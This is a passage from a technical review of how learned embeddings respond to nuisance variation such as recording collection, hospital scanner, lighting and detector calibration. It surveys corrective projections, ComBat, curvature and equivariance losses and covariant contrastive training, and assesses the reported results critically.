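In practice, datasets with nuisance variation rarely include a clean copy of each input. Wang and colleagues trained instrument classifiers on embeddings from one music collection and tested them on another, using IRMAS and OpenMIC, which differ in genre, recording length and labelling. With OpenL3 embeddings, the AUC on IRMAS was 0.933 for classifiers trained on IRMAS and 0.806 for those trained on OpenMIC. On OpenMIC, it was 0.872 and 0.801.

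To correct for this, they used LDA to find the direction that best separated the two collections and projected it out. This changed each of the three networks' average AUC by at most 0.002. Estimating a direction for each genre or instrument, or both, gave changes between −0.005 and +0.005. Adding nonlinear features before the projection gave a larger improvement in one case, from 0.801 to 0.818, but the nonlinear features alone accounted for 0.011 of that gain.

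The simplest correction, projecting out the LDA direction, did so little because the instrument classifiers were already almost perpendicular to that direction. Wang and colleagues report that the average absolute cosine between it and the classifiers' weights was at most 0.024 in all three networks. Random directions would average about 0.07 in VGGish's 128 dimensions, 0.035 in OpenL3's 512 and 0.025 in YAMNet's 1,024. The classifiers may still have been sensitive to the displacement between the collections, because LDA finds the direction that best separates them, and the displacement could be large in other directions that the projection left unchanged.

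As in the experiments on audio effects, a constant offset would not have lowered the AUC, because here every test recording came from the same collection. The loss of 7 to 13 points must therefore have other causes. One is that the labels mean different things in the two collections. Organs in IRMAS appear in pop, rock, jazz and blues and are mostly electric, while OpenMIC has many classical recordings, probably of pipe organs. IRMAS also labels only the main instrument in each excerpt, whereas OpenMIC labels others that are playing. Projection cannot correct for a difference in what the labels mean, and a direction that separates the collections may contain the information needed to recognise a pipe organ.

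### Hospitals and scanners

Pathologists diagnose cancer from stained slices of tissue, and hospitals differ in their stains, scanners and laboratory methods. Foundation models for pathology retain these differences. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined the nearest neighbours of each image in ten models' embeddings. In every model except Virchow2, an image's 200 nearest neighbours depended more on its hospital than on its cancer type.

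This affects diagnosis when hospital and disease are associated in the training data. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) introduced a measure of how well embeddings separate biology from confounders such as hospital. Across 20 models, the measure correlated closely with how much classifiers relied on shortcuts.

ComBat, a common linear correction, estimates a shift and a scale for each hospital and removes them while trying to preserve biological differences. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) applied it to six pathology models across four datasets and two ways of combining image patches into a diagnosis. A combined measure of accuracy and robustness got worse in 34 of the 48 cases and better in 14, falling by 0.63 percentage points on average.

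The chest-tube example suggests one possible reason. If a hospital contributes mostly tumour images, its average embedding partly reflects tumours, so subtracting that average removes some of the tumour signal. ComBat also applies the same adjustments to every image from a hospital, so it can't correct differences that depend on the tissue.

Projection helped some encoders more than others on images of white blood cells. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) removed the three leading directions that separated the average embeddings of different scanners, then retrained a linear classifier on images from one scanner and tested it on others. The cross-scanner score rose by 0.145 for a small DINOv2 model, 0.126 for a large DINOv2 model and 0.129 for a large CLIP model. It rose by only 0.01 to 0.05 for DinoBloom, an encoder made for blood cells, and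 hardly changed for BiomedCLIP.

These gains are much larger than those for audio effects or music collections. The projection also removed little of the signal, because only 3 to 16 per cent of the variance in the subspace that distinguishes cell types lay in the three scanner directions. But this overlap did not predict which encoders lost the most accuracy on new datasets (rank correlation −0.03). A small overlap limits how much signal a projection removes, but whether the projection helps also depends on how far the scanner moves the embeddings along directions the classifier uses.

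Retraining the encoder is the main alternative. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) improved every pathology model it tested on PathoROB, a benchmark covering 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres (*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, 2026). The robustness index, which measures how far biology outweighs medical centre in determining which images are neighbours, rose by between 0.048 and 0.366. The gains were smallest for models that were already robust, and nearest-neighbour classification accuracy fell slightly on one of the benchmark's datasets.

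These comparisons mostly use different tissue from each hospital, so they can't fully separate the effect of the scanner from differences between patients. *SCORPION* (2025) avoids this by scanning the same tissue on five scanners, using ten regions from each of 48 slides. Subtracting one scanner's embedding of a region from another's therefore gives a displacement with the patient and tissue held constant. In the paper's plots, scanners that seemed to overlap when the pairing was ignored separated clearly when it was taken into account.

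*One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) uses these pairs to compare a common mean shift, a separate shift for each scanner, an affine map and a method that shrinks selected directions. One test excludes a scanner from all fitting. This test matters most to a hospital buying a new scanner, because a projection fitted to known scanners can remove the new scanner's effect only if the new scanner moves embeddings in the same directions as the known ones.

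## Training encoders to simplify their response

Most of the measurements so far come from networks trained for other purposes. These measurements can show that an embedding's path bends, but not why. One possible cause is depth, since a long chain of nonlinear layers might make a complicated response unavoidable. Researchers can test this by changing only the training loss while keeping the architecture and data fixed. If the paths become straighter, depth alone did not make the bending unavoidable.

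### Losses for invariance, predictability and straightness

Jeon, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Task-Aware Routing of Experts for Equivariant Representation Learning*, give loss terms for invariance and for predictable change. Let T(x; a) be the image x after an alteration with settings a, such as the position of a crop or the strength of a colour change. The invariance loss compares the embeddings of two altered versions of the same image:

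L_inv = ℓ(f(T(x; a)), f(T(x; a′))),

where ℓ measures how different they are. An encoder that gives every image the same embedding would make this difference zero, so contrastive methods such as SimCLR also push the embeddings of different images apart.

For predictable change, a second network φ receives the original embedding and the settings a, and tries to predict the new embedding:

L_eq = ℓ(φ(f(x), a), f(T(x; a))).

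An invariant encoder could also satisfy this if φ returned its input unchanged. Jeon and colleagues discourage invariance by pushing apart the embeddings of different altered images, including two versions of the same original.

Their φ computes a displacement and adds it to the original embedding. Because φ has three layers, a low loss shows only that the change is predictable. A low loss would mean shared-direction linearity at each setting if the displacement depended only on a, or linear equivariance if it were the embedding multiplied by a matrix that depended only on a. They also apply the loss to the output of a small extra network that they discard after training, so even a linear φ would not guarantee that the encoder's own embedding responds linearly.

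Straightness requires a sequence of embeddings z₁, z₂, … with steps vₜ = zₜ₊₁ − zₜ. The curvature penalty is

L_curv = 1 − (vₜ · vₜ₊₁) / (‖vₜ‖ ‖vₜ₊₁‖),

or one minus the cosine of the turning angle. It is zero when the path keeps its direction. The penalty compares only steps within the same sequence, so it does nothing to give different sequences a shared direction.

### Straighter paths for planning

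*Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) used this penalty to train world models, which predict how the embedding of a scene changes when an agent acts. To plan, the model searches for actions whose predicted final embedding is close to that of a goal image. If the path to the goal is strongly curved, the distance between these embeddings is a poor measure of progress. Goroshin, Mathieu and LeCun had already penalised curvature in embeddings of video in 2015.

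The full loss is

L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ L_curv,

where ẑₜ₊₁ is the predicted embedding and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The encoder was either a ResNet trained from scratch or a frozen DINOv2 followed by a small trainable network, called a projector. The tasks were to cross a room through a door in a wall, to navigate two mazes, and to push the block in Push-T.

DINOv2's own features followed highly curved paths, with low cosines between successive steps. These cosines are averages over image patches, most of which show a static background in such scenes. Small changes in the background patches' features may be mostly noise, which would exaggerate the curvature, although plots of the leading principal components also show winding paths. Training with the prediction loss alone usually made the paths straighter, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of predicting abrupt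 turns. Adding the penalty straightened the paths further.

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when the planner chose all its actions in advance by gradient descent. "Grid" means the encoder kept a separate vector for each part of the image.

| Encoder | Curvature penalty | Wall | U-shaped maze | Medium maze | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 grid, no projector | No | 53 | 35 | 41 | 56 |
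| DINOv2 grid, projector | No | 80 | 44 | 72 | 70 |
| DINOv2 grid, projector | Yes | 91 | 94 | 83 | 77 |
| ResNet grid | No | 1 | 15 | 19 | 71 |
| ResNet grid | Yes | 85 | 65 | 81 | 71 |
| ResNet, single vector | No | 59 | 58 | 73 | 40 |
| ResNet, single vector | Yes | 87 | 63 | 79 | 59 |

Without the penalty, the ResNet grid's features had extremely high curvature in the first three tasks, so prediction alone does not always straighten paths. The grid also shows the largest gains from the penalty, but its runs without the penalty used a learning rate ten times lower. Wang and colleagues reduced the rate for those runs after finding that training grid encoders without the penalty degraded them badly. The single-vector ResNet used the same learning rate with and without the penalty, and the penalty raised its success rate by 5 to 28 percentage points. The reported uncertainties cover variation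 across sets of test episodes, not across training runs.

A straight path is not enough if the embedding lacks the information the task needs. When the projector compressed DINOv2's features into a single vector, the model solved 2 per cent of Push-T tasks with or without the penalty.

Wang and colleagues explain the benefit with a linear model, zₜ₊₁ = A zₜ + B aₜ, where aₜ is now the agent's action. If A is the identity matrix, each action adds the same vector to the embedding wherever the agent is, which is shared-direction linearity for actions. Let ε be the size of A − I. They prove that for a plan of K steps, the condition number of the planning problem is at most

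κ(B)² ((1 + ε)/(1 − ε))^(2(K−1)),

where κ(B) is the condition number of B. Gradient descent slows down as the condition number grows. With five steps, the factor that depends on ε is about 5 when ε is 0.1 and about 140 when it is 0.3. The result is an upper bound for a linear system, whereas the networks in the experiments are nonlinear.

These paths also differ from a parameter sweep. In the U-shaped maze, the agent's route bends round a wall, and the penalty favours an embedding that straightens this route. Two positions on opposite sides of the wall are close together in the image but many steps apart, so their embeddings have to be far apart. This is useful for planning, but it makes the embedding a more complicated function of position. Simplifying the response to a nuisance such as lighting would require training sequences in which only the lighting changes.

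### One architecture, several objectives

In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether depth is the cause. They trained the same small vision transformer, with 192 outputs, using different losses. They then changed the state of a simple video game in a straight line between two random settings and measured the arc-to-chord ratio of the embeddings. The games were Pong, Dino (in which a dinosaur jumps over a cactus) and Golf.

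None of the losses penalises curvature. MotionJEPA, the paper's own method, has a second encoder that embeds the difference between two successive frames. A small network must predict this embedding from those of the two frames, which therefore have to retain information about what moved. LeWM, the LeWorldModel method described earlier, pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution. LeWM-Flat applies this constraint across time as well as across sequences. SMWM trains the encoder so that another network can identify the action taken between two frames.

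The table gives the arc-to-chord ratio, followed by the error of a nonlinear readout of the game's state. An error of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than predicting the mean.

| Training | Pong | Dino | Golf |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 25.3, 0.116 | 13.7, 0.361 | 26.8, 0.776 |
| SMWM | 1.2, 0.657 | 7.6, 0.649 | 1.1, 0.727 |
| LeWM | 5.2, 0.658 | 4.8, 0.394 | 8.5, 0.763 |
| LeWM-Flat, tuned | 22.2, 0.008 | 15.6, 0.301 | 26.7, 0.299 |
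| MotionJEPA | 2.8, 0.004 | 5.8, 0.021 | 3.3, 0.061 |

SMWM produced almost perfectly straight paths in Pong and Golf by leaving out most of the game. In Pong, its embedding contained the positions of the bats, which the actions control, and almost nothing about the ball or the score. An encoder can therefore produce straight paths by discarding the features that would bend them. LeWM's low ratio in Dino has the same problem, since its embedding had lost all information about the dinosaur and most information about the cactus.

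The comparison between MotionJEPA and the tuned LeWM-Flat in Pong avoids this problem. Both encoders retained the ball, the bats and the score almost perfectly, yet MotionJEPA's ratio was 2.8 and LeWM-Flat's was 22.2. The encoders also have the same depth, so the difference must come from training. This result fits the earlier explanation that LeWorldModel's Gaussian constraint forces its embedding to curve.

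MotionJEPA's paths are simpler but not straight. A circular arc with a ratio of 2.8 would cover about 250 degrees. Some curvature is unavoidable in Golf because certain obstacles move in loops, and a continuous embedding that tracks an obstacle through a full loop must return to its starting point.

### Training with a model of the nuisance

When the nuisance is known in advance, training can include a model of its effect. *Covariant Contrastive Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Anomaly Detection* (Tong, Harris and Grosso, 2026) does this for particle physics. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider look for collisions that known physics does not explain, but a slightly miscalibrated detector can produce a similar discrepancy. The nuisance parameter ν multiplies the measured momentum of jets (sprays of particles) by e^ν. Its standard uncertainty is 2.5 per cent.

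The encoder compresses 57 measurements of each simulated collision into four numbers. A contrastive loss, L_con, groups collisions produced by the same physical process. Let n_ν(z) be the density of embeddings at z when the nuisance has value ν. Tong and colleagues want this density to satisfy

log(n_ν(z)/n₀(z)) = ν g(z),

where g is a neural network. They train g and the encoder together with the loss L_con + αL_cov, where α is 0.1 and L_cov is the average over several values of ν of

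Σ S(νg(z))² + Σ (1 − S(νg(z)))².

The first sum covers unshifted collisions and the second covers shifted ones. S is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. In effect, g learns to tell the two kinds of collision apart.

This condition describes how the density of a whole population changes, and g can be any nonlinear function of z, so it is not one of the six kinds of linearity in the opening table. Even shared-direction linearity would not exactly satisfy it. If the embeddings were Gaussian with unit variance in every direction, and the nuisance moved all of them by νv, the log ratio would be ν v·z − ν²‖v‖²/2, which contains a term in ν². The two conditions agree closely only when the shift is small.

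L_cov also does not penalise nonlinearity directly. It decreases when g separates shifted from unshifted collisions more accurately, so minimising it favours an encoder that makes the nuisance easy to detect with a model of this form, whereas training for invariance would make the nuisance hard to detect.

The method nevertheless worked in their main test. Tong and colleagues simulated 400 datasets at each of three values of ν, all without new physics, and calculated how anomalous each one looked after allowing for the nuisance. If the linear model is adequate, the results should have the same distribution at every ν. With the original encoder, the distributions clearly differed, and the p-values were 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 1 × 10⁻⁷ for shifts of one standard uncertainty up and down. With the jointly trained encoder, the p-values were 0.76 and 0.94.

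These last two values look somewhat better than they should, because Tong and colleagues refined the linear model and repeated the check until the distributions agreed. With 400 datasets at each setting, the test could also miss differences of several percentage points between the cumulative distributions. Adding a squared term to the nuisance model made little difference with the new encoder. Tong and colleagues do not report its effect with the original encoder, so a more flexible model might have fixed the problem without retraining.

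In an idealised test with no nuisance, joint training made three signals harder to detect. For one simulated signal, which made up 1 per cent of the data, the typical significance fell from 1.70 to 1.21 standard deviations. This may be because the encoder uses part of its four dimensions to represent the nuisance. In the realistic test, which allowed for the nuisance, the jointly trained encoder did at least as well as the original for every signal at ν = 0, and its results varied much less with ν.

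The study covers one nuisance parameter and uses four-dimensional embeddings, which worked best for anomaly detection among the sizes tested. Tong and colleagues leave higher-dimensional embeddings and multiple nuisance parameters to future work. It is therefore unclear whether the method would work for foundation models, whose embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

### Does predictable change help recognition?

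Early equivariant methods added a training task about the alteration applied to the input. E-SSL predicted which alteration had been applied, and AugSelf predicted the difference between the settings of two alterations. EquiMod instead predicted the embedding of the altered input. Jeon and colleagues compared AugSelf and EquiMod with SimCLR and with their own method, STAR, in which the invariance and equivariance losses share some of the extra networks used in training.

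They trained ResNet-50 on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, then used the frozen embeddings to classify images from 11 other datasets. Average accuracy was 68.4 per cent for SimCLR, 69.2 for AugSelf, 69.7 for EquiMod and 71.2 for the best version of STAR. On the original 100 classes, STAR's gain over SimCLR was smaller, from 83.4 to 84.8 per cent. Predicting alterations may help more on new datasets because classifying some of them requires details, such as the colour of a flower, that invariance training discards.

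CARE, which trains the encoder so that altering an input rotates its embedding, is the closest of these methods to linear equivariance. It averaged only 57.5 per cent on the 11 datasets. But with a smaller network trained on different images, it beat SimCLR by 3 points on the same datasets, so the rotation constraint may not be the cause of the poor result.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning*, found that the choice of layer matters. When they applied an equivariance loss closer to the output, measures of equivariance improved but recognition got worse. They therefore trained the final embedding for invariance and a middle layer for equivariance, using

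L_equiv = E[d(ρ_g(f₁(x₁)), f₁(x₂))].

Here f₁ is the first part of the network, x₁ and x₂ are two versions of an image, g is the geometric change from x₁ to x₂, and d measures the mismatch. The operation ρ_g is fixed in advance. For flips and quarter-turns, it only rearranges the grid of patch vectors, so it is an exact permutation matrix.

A small extra network processes the vectors before d compares them, so the loss does not require the vectors themselves to match. Random crops do not fit this scheme because they discard part of the image and have no inverse. Lee and colleagues therefore used crops only for the invariance loss.

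Adding this loss to the self-supervised method MoCo-v3 raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.84 percentage points and added less than 1 per cent to the training computation. Object detection, which depends on position, improved more. With the encoder frozen, the standard accuracy score on the COCO dataset rose by 1.7 points. Moving the equivariance losses of EquiMod and AugSelf to a middle layer also improved their accuracy. *Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation* (2025) likewise reports that classification benefits less from equivariance than tasks that label each part of an image do.

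In this approach, the layer with a known linear response is in the middle of the network. The later layers can still respond to a rotation in a complicated way, which is a drawback for someone who uses only the final embedding.

### Must supervised training keep the nuisance?

Training for a simpler response might conflict with training for accuracy. Rajput (2026), in *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*, argues that supervised training has to leave an encoder sensitive to nuisances that help predict the training labels. The theorem concerns a simple model in which the input consists of a signal s and a nuisance n, which are independent and Gaussian, and the label is

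y = w_s·s + ρ w_n·n + noise,

where w_s and w_n have length 1 and ρ > 0. An encoder f produces the embedding, and a decoder h predicts y from it. The decoder's output can change by at most L times the change in the embedding.

The proof is short. The predictor with the smallest average squared error is w_s·s + ρ w_n·n, so moving the input one unit along w_n must change the prediction by ρ. The decoder can magnify a change in the embedding by at most L, so the embedding must move at a rate of at least ρ/L on average. If the input receives random noise of variance σ² in each direction, the expected squared movement of the embedding is therefore at least

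σ²ρ²/L²,

for small σ.

This proof is correct, but its conclusion is narrower than the title suggests. It applies only when the nuisance improves the prediction even with the signal fully known, so correlation between the nuisance and the label is not enough. If trumpet recordings tend to be louder than flute recordings, but timbre always identifies the instrument, the theorem does not require any sensitivity to loudness. Rajput states this restriction, and offers only a qualitative argument for other losses and for deep networks.

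The bound also depends on the scale of the embedding. Dividing every embedding by 10 and letting the decoder compensate reduces the squared movement a hundredfold, but it also multiplies L by 10, so the bound falls a hundredfold too.

The theorem rules out invariance, but not linearisation. An encoder could output the two numbers w_s·s and ρ w_n·n, and a decoder could add them. The prediction would be optimal, the nuisance would move every embedding along the same direction, and projecting out that direction would leave the signal intact. An encoder that output only the sum would be equally accurate, but projecting out the nuisance would also remove the signal. The training loss is the same for both encoders, so an additional term, such as Kirti and Zylberberg's penalty on variation along the class averages, can affect which one is learned.

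Rajput concedes that the bound is far too low to predict the size of the effect, describing it as 100 to 1,000 times too small for a vision transformer trained on small photographs. An appendix suggests a much larger gap. It lists the movement along the 50 leading nuisance directions as 38.6, apparently 26,713 times the bound for a single direction. The total movement was 147.1, which would be about 100,000 times the bound. The theorem can therefore explain why some sensitivity remains, but not the amount.

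### New strengths and new transformations

Rajput also trained encoders with an invariance loss, ‖f(x) − f(x + δ)‖², where δ is random pixel noise, and applied the ordinary classification loss to both the clean and the noisy images. A network trained with noise of strength 0.05 classified 81 per cent of clean images correctly, but only 46 per cent of images with noise of strength 0.20. Training at 0.20 raised accuracy at that strength to 69 per cent without reducing accuracy on clean images.

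Transfer to other kinds of change was weaker. The next table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under each change, compared with clean images. The networks trained with noise were trained at a noise strength of about 0.1.

| Change to the image | Ordinary training | Noise and invariance loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise, strength 0.1 | 18.6 | 6.4 |
| Blur | 23.6 | 27.4 |
| Brightness reduced to 70 per cent | 5.9 | 6.2 |
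| Contrast reduced to 70 per cent | 6.6 | 6.4 |

The network trained with noise was about 10 points more accurate on clean images, so it also did better on blurred and darkened ones. But blurring and darkening reduced its accuracy about as much as they did for the network trained without noise, or more. A network trained on the same noisy examples without the invariance loss was just as accurate on noisy images, so even the improvement there came mainly from classifying noisy examples during training. These results come from one training run per method. In another of Rajput's experiments, on protein graphs, training with noise did help with unfamiliar changes, such as missing edges.

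Lee and colleagues' results on corrupted photographs also suggest limited transfer. Their equivariance loss used only flips, quarter-turns and changes of scale. It raised accuracy by 0.84 points on clean images and only slightly more, 1.11 points, on ImageNet-C, which contains blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images.

Training on altered images can change the response to those same alterations. Lin and colleagues found that this training doubled the invariance score at the narrowest layer of a network that labels every pixel, from about 0.09 to 0.18. But they tested the network on the same family of transformations used in training. The particle-physics test also stayed within the training range, since Tong and colleagues trained on shifts of up to two standard uncertainties and tested shifts of one.

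None of these experiments tests whether a path straightened over one range of transformation strengths stays straight beyond it. One could test this directly by training an encoder with the curvature penalty on brightness changes of up to 30 per cent, then measuring turning angles for larger brightness changes and for hue changes.
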